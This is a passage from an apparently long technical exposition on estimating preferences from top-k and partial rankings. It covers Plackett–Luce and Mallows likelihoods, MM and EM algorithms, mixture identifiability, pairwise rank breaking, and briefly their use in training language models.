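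Shortening ranked lists can also change who wins an election. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) shortened the ballots from 168 real elections and found that the winner could change with ballot length in a quarter of them. This happens because the counting rule uses a voter's later choices only after eliminating earlier ones. It doesn't mean that preference estimates from the shortened ballots are biased.

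Shortening the lists also doesn't help when people skip their favourites. If a student leaves out the school she likes best because she can't get in, the first school on her list isn't her favourite, and an analysis of first choices uses only that entry.

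## The exact likelihood of a top-k list under Plackett–Luce

If lists are honest and the rankings left off them are missing at random, an analyst can use every choice listed, not just the first. The likelihood of a list is then the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings that complete it, and under Plackett–Luce this sum has a simple exact form.

### Why the completions drop out

Take a list x₁, …, xₖ, and let Wₜ be the total weight of the items still available at step t, including every unlisted item. The probability of any completion is a product of two parts. The first covers the k choices on the list and is the same for every completion. The second is the Plackett–Luce probability of ordering the unlisted items among themselves. The sum is therefore

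$$\sum_{\pi \in C(\tau)} P(\pi) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{w_{x_t}}{W_t}\right) \times \sum_{\text{orders of unlisted items}} P(\text{order})$$

The last sum equals 1, by induction on the number of items. A single item has only one order, with probability 1. If the probabilities of all orders of any m − 1 items add up to 1, then with m items, the orders that start with item i have a total probability of i's weight divided by the weight of all m. Adding this up over the m possible first items gives 1. The likelihood of the top-k list is therefore the product of the first k choice probabilities.

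For example, if A, B, C and D have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the top-2 list "A, B" has probability 0.4 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.2. Its completions A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C have probabilities 0.133 and 0.067, which add up to 0.2. Even with 14 candidates, the probability of a one-name ballot is a single fraction. Awadelkarim and Ugander use this product of fractions in their models of school applications.

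Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves a related result for subset rankings. If the other items could rank anywhere, summing the probabilities of all full rankings that agree with the observed order removes those items from the denominators. In a top-k list, the unlisted items must rank below the listed ones, so they remain in the denominators.

### One peak at most

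For lists of different lengths, the log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of all the choice probabilities. If person j lists kⱼ items, it is

$$\ell = \sum_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{k_j} \left[\log w_{x_{jt}} - \log W_{jt}\right]$$

where x with subscript jt is person j's choice at step t, and W with the same subscript is the weight then available. The same function appears in *PLMIX* (2016), which describes an R package for top-k lists.

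This function is concave in the log-weights, meaning that it never curves upwards. Its first term is a log-weight, which is linear. The second term is −log W. If each item's log-weight changes at its own constant rate v, the second derivative of log W is the variance of v when an item is drawn with its current choice probability. A variance can't be negative, so log W is convex and −log W is concave. Any sum of such terms is also concave.

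The variance is zero only if v is the same for every available item. All items are available at the first choice, so the function is flat only when every log-weight changes by the same amount. Such a change multiplies all the weights by a common factor and leaves the model unchanged. Once the analyst scales the weights to sum to 1, the function has at most one maximum, so a search that keeps increasing the function can't get stuck at a lower local maximum.

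### Hunter's algorithm, step by step

Maximising the log-likelihood directly is awkward because each denominator mixes many weights. Hunter's minorise–maximise (MM) algorithm repeatedly replaces the function with a simpler one that lies below it and touches it at the current weights. It relies on the inequality

$$-\log x \ge 1 - \log y - \frac{x}{y}$$

which holds for all positive x and y, with equality only when x = y. Setting x to the new available weight and y to the current one replaces each logarithm of a sum with the sum itself. The weights then separate, and the maximum has a formula. Since the simpler function never exceeds the true one, raising it can't lower the likelihood.

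For top-k lists, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Count how often people chose each item, at any position. Leave out the last place on a full ranking, where there was no choice to make.
3. For each choice in the data, calculate 1 divided by the total weight of the items available.
4. For each item, add up these reciprocals over all the choices at which it was available, including those on lists that never name it.
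5. Divide the item's count from step 2 by its total from step 4 to get its new weight.
6. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and repeat from step 3 until they stop changing.

In the example of 1,000 voters, half of whom name only a favourite, there are 1,000 first choices and 500 second choices. Voters chose A 771 times, B 420 times and C 309 times. A was available at every first choice, at the second choice on the 240 full ballots that start with B, and on the 160 that start with C. Its update is

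$$w_A^{\text{new}} = \frac{771}{\dfrac{1000}{w_A + w_B + w_C} + \dfrac{240}{w_A + w_C} + \dfrac{160}{w_A + w_B}}$$

Starting from weights of 1/3, this gives 771/1,600 = 0.482, or 0.487 after rescaling.

| Update | A | B | C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −1,445.2 |
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.306 | 0.207 | −1,347.2 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.301 | 0.201 | −1,346.8 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −1,346.8 |

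The updates settle at the true weights.

Larger problems take longer, but each update takes little computation. Hunter fitted the model to 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season in 26 updates, using about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. A modified version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood to choose each step, needed 14.45 million. MM algorithms tend to slow down as they approach the maximum, and *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that they converge at essentially the same rate as gradient descent, the basic method of following the likelihood's slope.

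### When a finite estimate exists

The log-likelihood may have no maximum at positive weights, because it can keep rising as some weights shrink towards zero. We can check for this by drawing an arrow from one item to another whenever somebody ranked the first above the second, counting listed items as above unlisted ones. Hunter shows that a unique estimate with positive weights exists exactly when this graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. If no item in some group ever ranks above an item outside it, halving the weights of the whole group always raises the likelihood.

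When everyone chooses from the same items, this condition is easy to check, because any item that somebody ranks first has an arrow to every other item. Each remaining item therefore needs only a chain of arrows leading to an item that somebody ranks first. If each person names only one favourite, every item needs at least one vote.

An item that nobody lists gets a weight of zero, and the other estimates are the same as if it had never been an option. Zero is often a poor estimate. For example, an item with 1% of the total weight has a 37% chance of not appearing on any of 100 one-item lists. In the NASCAR data, four of the original 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter removed them before fitting the model.

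Sparse data can also produce estimates that are finite but hard to believe. P. Jones ran one NASCAR race and finished fourth, while M. Martin ran all 36 and finished about twelfth on average. The model's estimated weight for Jones was nearly eight times Martin's.

A prior distribution makes such estimates less extreme. If each weight has a gamma prior with shape a and rate b, the update adds a − 1 to the item's count and b to its total of reciprocals. For one-name lists, a shape of 2 is equivalent to adding one imaginary vote per item. Suppose 100 people cast 70 votes for A, 25 for B, 5 for C and none for D. With this prior, D's estimated weight is 1/104, or just under 1%, and A's falls only from 0.70 to 0.68. D's estimate comes entirely from the prior, so an analyst should check how much it changes under other reasonable priors.

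R-universe's *Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings* describes two other options in the R package PlackettLuce. One connects the graph by adding artificial rankings that compare the real items with a hypothetical item. The other puts a normal prior on the log-weights.

### How much each extra rank adds

The *Fisher information* measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, on average. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to it. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, calculate it one choice at a time for items of equal weight. Their calculation is for subset rankings, but stopping it after k choices gives the result for top-k lists. A choice among m items provides 1 − 1/m units of information, so a top-k list from n items provides

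$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n-t+1}\right)$$

The table expresses this as a share of the information in a full ranking.

| Items listed | Five items on offer | 14 items on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 9% |
| 2 | 57% | 17% |
| 3 | 82% | 26% |
| 4 | 100% | 34% |
| 10 | – | 82% |
| 13 | – | 100% |

With 14 items, the tenth choice adds almost as much information as the first. With five items, a survey in which people name only their favourite needs about 3,400 people to match the precision of full rankings from 1,000.

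When the weights differ, later choices are most useful for comparing unpopular items. Suppose again that A, B and C have weights of 14, 5 and 1, and that there are N voters. If everyone names only a favourite, the estimated log of the ratio of A's weight to B's has a variance of about 5.4/N. For the ratio of B's weight to C's, the variance is 24/N, because so few people name C. Asking for a second choice reduces these variances to 4.6/N and 6.7/N. Most voters put A first, so their second choices compare B and C directly.

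Hajek and colleagues also tested their theory by simulation, splitting full rankings of 1,024 items into rankings of smaller random groups while keeping the total number of ranked items the same. Going from complete rankings to pairs increased the mean squared error about fourfold when the items had equal weights and about sixfold when the weights varied widely. They also proved that, when the groups are random, maximum likelihood comes within a logarithmic factor of the best accuracy any method can guarantee.

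*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) covers top-k lists of different lengths. Han and Xu prove that the estimates are consistent and approximately normal as the number of items grows, if each person chooses from a limited number of items and the comparisons connect the items well enough. In their formula, each additional rank reduces the variance. They assume that list lengths don't depend on preferences, so their theorems don't cover every case in which ranks are missing at random.

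### Standard errors and Bayesian fits

Han and Xu's variance formula averages over all the lists people might have written, which takes too long for full rankings of 14 horses. The observed information, which Seaman and colleagues recommend when data are missing at random, can be computed from only the choices people made. Each choice contributes a matrix that depends on the choice probabilities of the available items. Adding these matrices, fixing one log-weight at zero and inverting the result gives the variances.

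For the 1,000 ballots, the log of the ratio of A's weight to B's has a standard error of about 0.064. The estimated ratio is 1.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.47 to 1.89.

Hunter warns against treating such standard errors as the true spread of the estimates over repeated samples. That spread isn't finite, because an item can win or lose every comparison by chance, which makes its estimated log-weight infinite. The standard errors also depend on the reference item. Hunter measured the NASCAR drivers against A. Cameron, who ran only one race, and even drivers who ran all 36 had standard errors of about 1.05. To compare two other drivers, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between their estimated log-weights.

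A Bayesian analysis produces a distribution of plausible weights instead of one estimate and a standard error. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* uses a method from Caron and Doucet (2012) that closely resembles Hunter's algorithm. The method draws a random waiting time for each choice, with a mean equal to the reciprocal from step 3. It then draws each item's weight from a gamma distribution that depends on the item's count and the sum of the waiting times for the choices where the item was available. Repeating these two draws many times produces a sample from the posterior distribution.

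The latent block model groups both rankers and items, so that items in the same block share a weight within each group of rankers. In its main application, the rankers are 2,617 tumour samples, and each sample's ranking orders genes by how active they are. The analysis uses the top 500 of 1,247 genes from each sample and keeps the unlisted genes in every denominator.

The fitted model has 19 groups of samples and 259 blocks of genes. It fits the samples better than a model with 12 groups of samples and a separate weight for every gene, and it needs 4,921 weights instead of 14,964. In simulations with 160 items and equal-sized groups that differed moderately, such a model's average score for recovering the groups rose from 0.78 with 16 listed items to 0.99 with 64, where 1 is perfect. These averages exclude runs that failed a convergence check. When the groups differed only slightly, just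 one of 16 simulated datasets with 16 listed items passed that check.

### Confidence sets for ranks

People often care more about an item's rank than its weight. Ranks are whole numbers that can jump when two weights are close, so the usual normal approximation doesn't apply. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) explains that the ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates the ranks on resampled data, can fail for the same reason. Bayesian intervals for ranks may also contain the true rank less often than their stated probability.

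One existing approach compares the weights in pairs. An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number that are clearly worse. With the 1,000 ballots, all three differences are clear even after correcting for three comparisons, so the order is A, B, C. With 100 ballots in the same proportions, A is still first, but B and C could each be second or third.

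These comparisons rely on approximate standard errors, which can be poor in small samples. Chandra and Xie instead model the data as the result of the true parameters and random noise with a known distribution. The data would reveal the true ranks if the noise value were observed. Because it isn't, their method considers every noise value in a region that has a 95% chance of containing the real one, and keeps every set of ranks consistent with the data for at least one of those values. The sets it keeps include the true ranks at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size.

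The method also covers partial rankings under Plackett–Luce. Checking every possible order is impractical with many items, so a faster version searches only a simulated set of candidate orders. Its guarantee is slightly weaker because the true order may not be among them.

### Top choices and partial orders in language-model training

Developers use the same likelihood to train language models on comparisons between responses. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, a response's score depends on how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model. The exponential of the score is the response's Plackett–Luce weight, and training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences more probable.

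*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow instructions with many requirements. For each instruction, the researchers create one response that meets all the requirements and several that miss or violate some. Nobody ranks the bad responses against one another, so the data are top-1 lists. The probability of each list is the good response's weight divided by the total weight of all the responses. With a single bad response, this reduces to ordinary DPO. Hong and colleagues argue that more bad responses provide a stronger training signal, and their experiments support this. The Fisher information also increases, from 0.5 units for a choice between two equally weighted responses to 0.8 for a choice among five.

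Sometimes even the best response is unclear. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, check each response with several automatic tests. One response beats another only if it passes all the same tests and at least one more. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes test 3 and program C passes test 1. A beats C, but B isn't comparable with either. Three of the six full rankings agree with this:

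- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- B, A, C

With weights of 14, 5 and 1, their probabilities add up to 0.583 + 0.117 + 0.233 = 0.933, or 14/15. The sum doesn't depend on B's weight, as in Hunter's result for subset rankings. For most partial orders, the sum doesn't simplify to a single product, but Yamashita and colleagues still calculate it exactly by building it up over subsets of the responses. In their coding experiments, with eight responses per prompt, this added less than 0.1% to training time.

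In one experiment, a small program generator had to learn to pass 60 tests. In all 15 runs, training on partial orders raised its chance of passing every test to 90%, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. A standard method that rewarded the share of tests passed reached that level in only seven runs, even with 512,000 programs. In one version of the task, that method reached an average pass rate of 98% while almost never passing one particular test. Training on partial orders also gave better results on two coding benchmarks.

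These results show that the sum works well as a training objective, but using it to measure preferences would require a further assumption. The same full ranking can be consistent with two different partial orders even when neither extends the other, so the choice of which comparisons to report may carry information, as in the Monty Hall problem.

### When Plackett–Luce is wrong

The product formula is exact only if Plackett–Luce describes the population. Under this model, a ranking always becomes more probable when a heavier item swaps places with a lighter one directly above it. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) uses this to prove that the model has only one peak, the ranking from heaviest to lightest. A single Plackett–Luce model therefore can't describe groups with opposing preferences, and its best fit puts substantial probability on rankings between theirs.

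Suppose half the voters rank the candidates A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so nobody puts B first. Fitting Plackett–Luce to everyone's full ranking gives weights of about 0.29 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.29 for C, which implies that B is the most common first choice. The fitted model also puts 66% of the probability on the four rankings that nobody holds.

The estimates also depend on how many items people list, even when list length is unrelated to preferences. Suppose a random half of each camp stops after one name. The weights become about 0.36 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.36 for C, so B falls from first place to last. If everyone stops after one name, B's weight is zero. The censoring is ignorable in all three cases, but no true weights exist, so the best-fitting weights depend on which choices the data include.

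Chapman and Staelin's comparison of successive choices would show the problem here, because B's estimated weight is 0 using only first choices and 0.41 using full rankings.

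## Mallows models, mixtures and the EM algorithm

Under Plackett–Luce, the likelihood of a top-k list can be computed without considering the order of the unlisted items. Under the Mallows model and most others, the likelihood is a sum of (n − k)! terms, one for each possible order of those items.

To avoid adding up the terms one by one, analysts use algebra to reduce the sum to a short formula where the model allows it, and otherwise use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing ranks and refitting the model.

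### A closed form for the Mallows model

Fligner and Verducci found the formula for the Kendall distance in 1986. It comes from building the ranking from the top and counting disagreements with the central ranking along the way. Suppose m items remain and the person picks one that has j of the others above it in the central ranking. This puts the item ahead of those j others, so the choice adds exactly j to the Kendall distance. With q = e^(−c), the factor by which each disagreement lowers a ranking's probability, the choice has probability

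$$\frac{q^{\,j}}{1 + q + q^2 + \cdots + q^{m-1}}$$

The product of these fractions over all n steps is the Mallows probability of the full ranking, and the product of their denominators is Z(c). After k choices, the probabilities of all the ways to continue add up to 1, so the likelihood of a top-k list is the product of the first k fractions.

For example, let the central ranking be A, B, C, D and let q be 1/2. The top-2 list "B, D" involves two choices.

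| Choice | Items left | Items left that the centre ranks higher | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, B, C, D | A | (1/2) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 4/15 |
| D | A, C, D | A, C | (1/4) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 1/7 |

The list has probability 4/15 × 1/7, or about 0.038. Its completion B, D, A, C has three disagreements with the centre and probability 0.025, while B, D, C, A has four disagreements and probability 0.013. These two probabilities also add up to 0.038.

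*Non-Parametric Modeling of Partially Ranked Data* (Lebanon and Mao, 2008) extends the formula to any ranking made of tiers, such as a ballot that approves A and D without ordering them. Every completion has the same disagreements between tiers. Here there are two, because D ranks above B and C, and they contribute q² = 1/4. Within a tier every order is possible, so each tier contributes the Z of a smaller Mallows model, which is 1 + q = 3/2 for two items. Dividing 1/4 × 3/2 × 3/2 by the Z for four items, 4.92, gives a probability of 0.114.

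The denominators in the formula depend only on how many items are left, so the best-fitting centre is the ranking that reverses the fewest of the pairs ordered in people's lists. No known method finds this ranking quickly in every case with many items.

A single Mallows model is also very restrictive. Whatever the value of c, first-choice shares must shrink by a constant factor from each item to the next in the central ranking, as they do in the four-item example, where they are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The first-choice shares in the 1980 psychologists' election don't fit this pattern. Even the best-fitting constant factor gives a chi-squared statistic of about 37, far above the 5% critical value of 7.8. Fligner and Verducci's generalised model has a separate concentration for each position, but its first-choice shares must also shrink by a constant factor.

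### Other distances

Short formulas like this are rare. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, looked for another distance that has one and chose the "reverse major index". It counts only disagreements between neighbours in a person's ranking, and gives more weight to those near the top. With four items, a disagreement between the first and second places adds 3 to the distance, one between the second and third adds 2, and one between the third and fourth adds 1. The ranking D, B, A, C has a Kendall distance of 4 from A, B, C, D, but a reverse major index of 3 + 2 = 5.

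This distance is most useful when people choose from different sets of items. In any set, the item that the centre ranks highest is the most popular, and each later item's share of first choices is q times the previous one's. Under the Kendall distance, even first-choice probabilities for such sets require a fairly complicated algorithm. The disadvantage of the index is that it ignores some disagreements. With q = 1/2, the list "B, D" is twice as probable as under the Kendall distance, because B's place above A doesn't count when D is between them.

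Another option is to define a Mallows model directly on top-k lists, without completions. Chierichetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2018) do this in *Mallows Models for Top-k Lists*, using a distance between lists. Lebanon and Mao had earlier warned that a model defined directly on partial rankings of different lengths could give a higher probability to someone's top two being A and B, in that order, than to A being their favourite, which is impossible. The problem doesn't arise when all the lists have the same length.

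### One round of EM by hand

EM doesn't need a closed form. Beckett applied it to the Mallows model with partial rankings in 1993. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a starting model, for instance one in which all full rankings are equally probable.
2. In the *E-step*, divide the people who gave each list among its completions, in proportion to the probabilities under the current model.
3. In the *M-step*, refit the model to the resulting full rankings as if they were real data.
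4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 700 voters follow a Mallows model with centre A, B, C and c = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Each names only a favourite, and 400 name A, 200 name B and 100 name C. The starting model has c = 0, which makes all six rankings equally probable, so the first E-step splits each group of voters equally between the two rankings that begin with their favourite.

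For the M-step, the maximum-likelihood value of c is the one at which the model's expected number of disagreements equals the average in the data. With three items, the expected number is

$$\frac{q + 2q^2}{1 + q + q^2} + \frac{q}{1 + q}$$

where the first term comes from first choices and the second from second choices. After the first E-step, the average is 750/700, or 1.071. Setting the formula equal to this gives q = 0.617, which means c = 0.483.

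The second E-step uses the new model, in which the two unlisted candidates follow the central order with probability 1/(1 + q), or 62%. It now assigns the ranking A, B, C to 247 of the 400 voters who named A.

| | Disagreements with A, B, C | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 200 | 247 | 267 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 200 | 153 | 133 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 100 | 124 | 133 |
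| B, C, A | 2 | 100 | 76 | 67 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 50 | 62 | 67 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 50 | 38 | 33 |
| Average disagreements | | 1.071 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| New estimate of c | | 0.483 | 0.630 | 0.693 |

The first round amounts to random completion, so its estimate of c matches the 0.48 found earlier.

In this example, each round of EM reduces the error in c to about 30% of its previous size, because the missing second choices would have provided about 30% of a full ranking's information about c. EM therefore needs more rounds when lists are shorter. The closed form is faster here because the shares of 400, 200 and 100 halve at each place, which immediately gives q = 1/2.

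No round of EM can lower the likelihood of the observed lists, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum rather than the global one, so analysts usually try several starting points. This form of EM also assumes that the censoring process is ignorable.

### Mixtures of Mallows models

EM is especially useful for mixtures, where each person's group is unknown. The E-step then estimates group membership as well as the missing ranks.

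Suppose an electorate has two equal camps with centres A, B, C and C, B, A, each following a Mallows model with q = 1/2. A ballot listing only A has probability 4/7 in the first camp and 1/7 in the second, so a voter who casts one belongs to the first camp with probability 80%. That probability is 89% for a full ballot of A, B, C and 67% for A, C, B. Among voters who rank A first, two-thirds of the first camp and one-third of the second prefer B to C, so the E-step assigns 60% of the ballots listing only A to A, B, C.

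*Cluster Analysis of Heterogeneous Rank Data* (Busse, Orbanz and Buhmann, 2007) uses a mixture of Mallows models to cluster rankings of different lengths. The closed form makes this practical because it gives each list's probability in each group without summing over the list's possible completions. The M-step is the difficult part, since it has to find a new centre for every group.

Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, make the M-step much easier by changing the distance. The Spearman distance adds up the squared differences between each item's ranks in two rankings. If item i has rank rᵢ in a person's ranking and ρᵢ in the centre, then

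$$\sum_i (r_i - \rho_i)^2 = \sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_i \rho_i^2 - 2\sum_i r_i\rho_i$$

The first two sums are the same for all full rankings, so the best centre makes the third as large as possible on average. This centre orders the items by their average rank, so we can find it by sorting instead of searching through all n! possible centres.

However, the E-step is harder than under the Kendall distance. It has no closed form for a top-k list, so Crispino and colleagues go through the list's completions one by one. The normalising constant also has no simple formula, and they approximate it when there are more than 14 items.

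They tested the method on simulated data from a single group. Each of 100 datasets contained 500 full rankings, from which they removed between two and six of the bottom places at random. They used two patterns of removal, one deleting four places on average and the other five. The table gives the results for full rankings and for the pattern on which the method did worse.

| | 10 items, full | 10 items, censored | 15 items, full | 15 items, censored |
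|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in concentration | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Found the exact centre | 100% | 96% | 100% | 90% |
| Found the right number of groups | 99% | 83% | 100% | 82% |

The estimates of the centre and concentration lost little accuracy, but the method found the wrong number of groups in more than one in six datasets. The test was mild, since every list included at least four of ten items, or nine of fifteen, and list length didn't depend on preferences.

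Crispino and colleagues also applied the method to 507 people in Italy who each ranked their five favourite reading genres out of 11. Each list can be completed to a full ranking in 720 ways. They found three groups, with 33%, 23% and 44% of the readers. The smallest group favoured fantasy, thrillers, horror and comics, and consisted mostly of teenagers. Readers in the largest group put novels and classics first and tended to be older and more educated. The model didn't use age or education, so these patterns suggest that the groups reflect real differences in taste.

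### Riffled independence and partial rankings

*Riffled independence*, the model that Huang and colleagues fitted to the election ballots, ranks groups of items separately and then interleaves them. It makes the E-step fast without requiring a central ranking. In one of their examples, people rank corn, peas, apples and oranges. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of the vegetable order, the fruit order and the *interleaving*, which is the pattern of vegetables and fruits in the full ranking. The ranking corn, oranges, peas, apples has the interleaving vegetable, fruit, vegetable, fruit.

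The top-1 list "corn" means that a vegetable comes first overall and corn comes first among the vegetables. If these two independent events have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the list has probability 0.42. The E-step rules out interleavings that start with a fruit, rules out vegetable orders that start with peas, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The probabilities for the order of the fruits don't change. The amount of computation grows with the number of parameters rather than the number of completions. For the 1980 election, the model has 11 free parameters, compared with 119 for a model that allows any probabilities for the 120 rankings.

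Other kinds of observation don't separate like this. Suppose we learn that corn is in third place. If the interleaving is vegetable, fruit, vegetable, fruit, then peas must rank above corn. If it is fruit, fruit, vegetable, vegetable, then corn must rank above peas. The order of the vegetables and the interleaving now depend on each other, so we can't update them separately.

Huang and colleagues prove that an observation separates for every possible grouping of the items exactly when it consists of ordered tiers. Top-k lists qualify because they have one item in each of the first k tiers and all the others in the last, but a subset ranking such as "apples above peas" does not. The theorem doesn't rule out using such data, but an exact method would need something more complicated than separate updates, and Huang and colleagues suspect approximations may be necessary.

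The Mallows model with the Kendall distance is a special case in which the groups split off one item at a time. This gives another explanation for Fligner and Verducci's closed form. When the groups are unknown, Huang and colleagues draw random completions in the E-step and pass them to an existing method for finding groups in full rankings.

The model is still an approximation. In the 1980 election, it underestimated the votes for Kiesler, who won. Huang and colleagues suggest that some members may have voted strategically by ranking strong rivals of their favourites lower, but they didn't test this.

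### Kernel estimation

Lebanon and Mao make even fewer assumptions about the population. Their *kernel estimator* centres a small Mallows distribution on each observed ranking and averages them all. For a top-k list, it puts one on every completion, with equal weights:

$$\hat{P}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|C(\tau_j)|} \sum_{\pi' \in C(\tau_j)} \frac{e^{-c\,d(\pi,\pi')}}{Z(c)}$$

Here N is the number of people, and |C(τⱼ)| is the number of completions of person j's list. Increasing c smooths the estimate less, which keeps it closer to the data. For common types of partial ranking, algebra similar to that used for the closed form makes the amount of computation independent of the number of items.

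The kernel estimator can have several peaks, whereas a single Mallows model has only one. In rankings of four films, numbered 1 to 4, the Mallows model had its peak at 2, 1, 3, 4. The kernel estimator had its highest peak at 2, 3, 1, 4 and a second at 4, 1, 2, 3.

However, equal weights amount to random completion and cause the same kind of bias. With the 700 one-name ballots and little smoothing, the estimator gives A, B, C and A, C, B about 29% each, although the true shares are 38% and 19%. Lebanon and Mao prove that the estimator is consistent for full rankings, but for partial rankings their bounds show that bias may increase while variance falls.

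Accepting some bias to reduce variance can be worthwhile when there are many items. Lebanon and Mao took the ratings of about 10,000 people who had each scored 100 jokes, converted them to rankings, and made the training data less detailed. Their estimator predicted new partial rankings better when trained only on which jokes each person had scored above a threshold than when trained on the full rankings. With 100 items, even thousands of full rankings cover a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias. The researchers chose what to remove, so the result doesn't show how the estimator performs when people stop ranking for their own reasons.

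### How long lists must be to separate groups

A mixture model is *identifiable* if different populations always produce different distributions of lists, unless they differ only in how their groups are labelled. If it isn't, two quite different populations can produce the same distribution, and no method can use the lists to tell them apart.

Top-1 lists cannot separate Plackett–Luce groups, because a single model with weights equal to the overall first-choice shares fits the lists perfectly. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove more generally that a mixture of g groups is not identifiable if no list names more than 2g − 2 items. Lists of up to two names are therefore too short for two groups, and lists of up to four are too short for three.

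Their proof method leads to a simple example with two electorates of 1,500 voters and four candidates, A, B, C and D. Each electorate has two Plackett–Luce groups that differ in their weight for A. In every group, the weights add up to 1, and B, C and D have equal weights.

| | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1,100 voters, A's weight 0.2 | 1,150 voters, A's weight 0.3 |
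| Smaller group | 400 voters, A's weight 0.4 | 350 voters, A's weight 0.1 |
| A in first place | 380 | 380 |
| A in second place | 360 | 360 |
| A in third place | 354 | 343 |
| A in last place | 406 | 417 |

The two electorates produce the same top-2 lists in the same proportions, but the smaller group is unusually keen on A in the first electorate and unusually cool towards A in the second. An analyst with only top-2 lists couldn't tell whether A has a minority of enthusiasts or of opponents.

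Zhao and Xia prove that top-3 lists always identify two groups when there are at least four items. Top-2 lists are also enough if the data include separate comparisons of every pair of items. A survey designed to find two groups should therefore ask for at least three choices or add the paired comparisons. In principle, it is enough to ask a randomly chosen part of the sample for the longer lists.

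In practice, the sample may have to be very large. The expected third-place counts in the example differ by only 11 voters in 1,500. The difference would reach two standard errors with top-3 lists from about 9,000 voters. Fewer lists would be enough if the groups had more distinct tastes.

Zhao and Xia leave open how long the lists must be to guarantee that three or more groups are identifiable. They cite an earlier result showing that, with full rankings of many items, the groups are identifiable except in rare special cases. With ten items, this result applies to mixtures of up to 24 groups.

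With few items, even full rankings can be too short to distinguish the groups in a mixture. A full ranking of five candidates is equivalent to a top-4 list, so the 1980 election ballots aren't enough to reliably separate three or more Plackett–Luce groups. Mollica and Tardella's seven-group mixture can still describe the ballots well, but its fit is not evidence that the association had seven distinct groups of voters.

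Zhao and Xia also note that EM is often slow for these mixtures and that its consistency is uncertain. For two groups, they instead choose the parameters whose predicted frequencies of selected partial rankings are closest to the observed ones. They prove that this method is consistent, and in their experiments on large datasets it was faster and more accurate than an existing EM algorithm.

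## Breaking top-k lists into pairwise comparisons

Pairwise breaking replaces each ranking with comparisons between two items. The top-2 list "A, B" from five items becomes seven comparisons: A beats B, C, D and E, and B beats C, D and E. The analyst pools the comparisons from all the lists and fits a pairwise model, usually Bradley–Terry, in which item i beats item j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). This is the Plackett–Luce model restricted to two items, so the weights have the same meaning in both models.

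The main advantage of breaking lists into pairs is speed. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) estimates the weights by solving linear equations built from the pair counts. In simulations with ten items, this took less time than one update of Hunter's algorithm and was about as accurate as Hunter's algorithm after ten updates.

Khetan and Oh see no computational gain from breaking top-k lists, because the Plackett–Luce likelihood is already quick to maximise. Breaking helps more when people's answers make the likelihood slow to compute. For example, if each person reveals only which item is in tenth place and which items are above and below it, the exact likelihood sums over all 9! = 362,880 orders of the items above, and breaking avoids this sum.

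### Comparisons from one list are not independent

Ranking A above B and B above C implies ranking A above C. A pairwise model counts "A beats C" as a third, independent answer, so its standard errors are too small.

When all n items have equal weights and everyone gives a full ranking, the true variance of the estimated log-weights is (n + 1)/3 times the variance calculated as if the comparisons were independent. With five items, it is twice as large. With 14, it is five times as large, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 62% of the time. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives a formula that corrects the variance by measuring how much whole rankings vary from person to person. Resampling people, rather than individual comparisons, also works.

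Breaking lists into pairs also makes the estimates somewhat less precise. In the same setting, counting every pair equally gives a variance that is higher than the full likelihood's by 9% with five items and 18% with 14.

### Which comparisons are safe

Whether the estimates are consistent depends on which comparisons the analyst keeps and how the analyst weights them. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, found the exact rule for Plackett–Luce. An analyst who compares the item in some position with any item below it must compare it with every item below it, and must give those comparisons equal weight. Different positions can have different weights, including zero. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved this for the linear-equation method, and Zhao and Xia proved that the same rule is necessary and sufficient when fitting Bradley–Terry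 by maximum likelihood.

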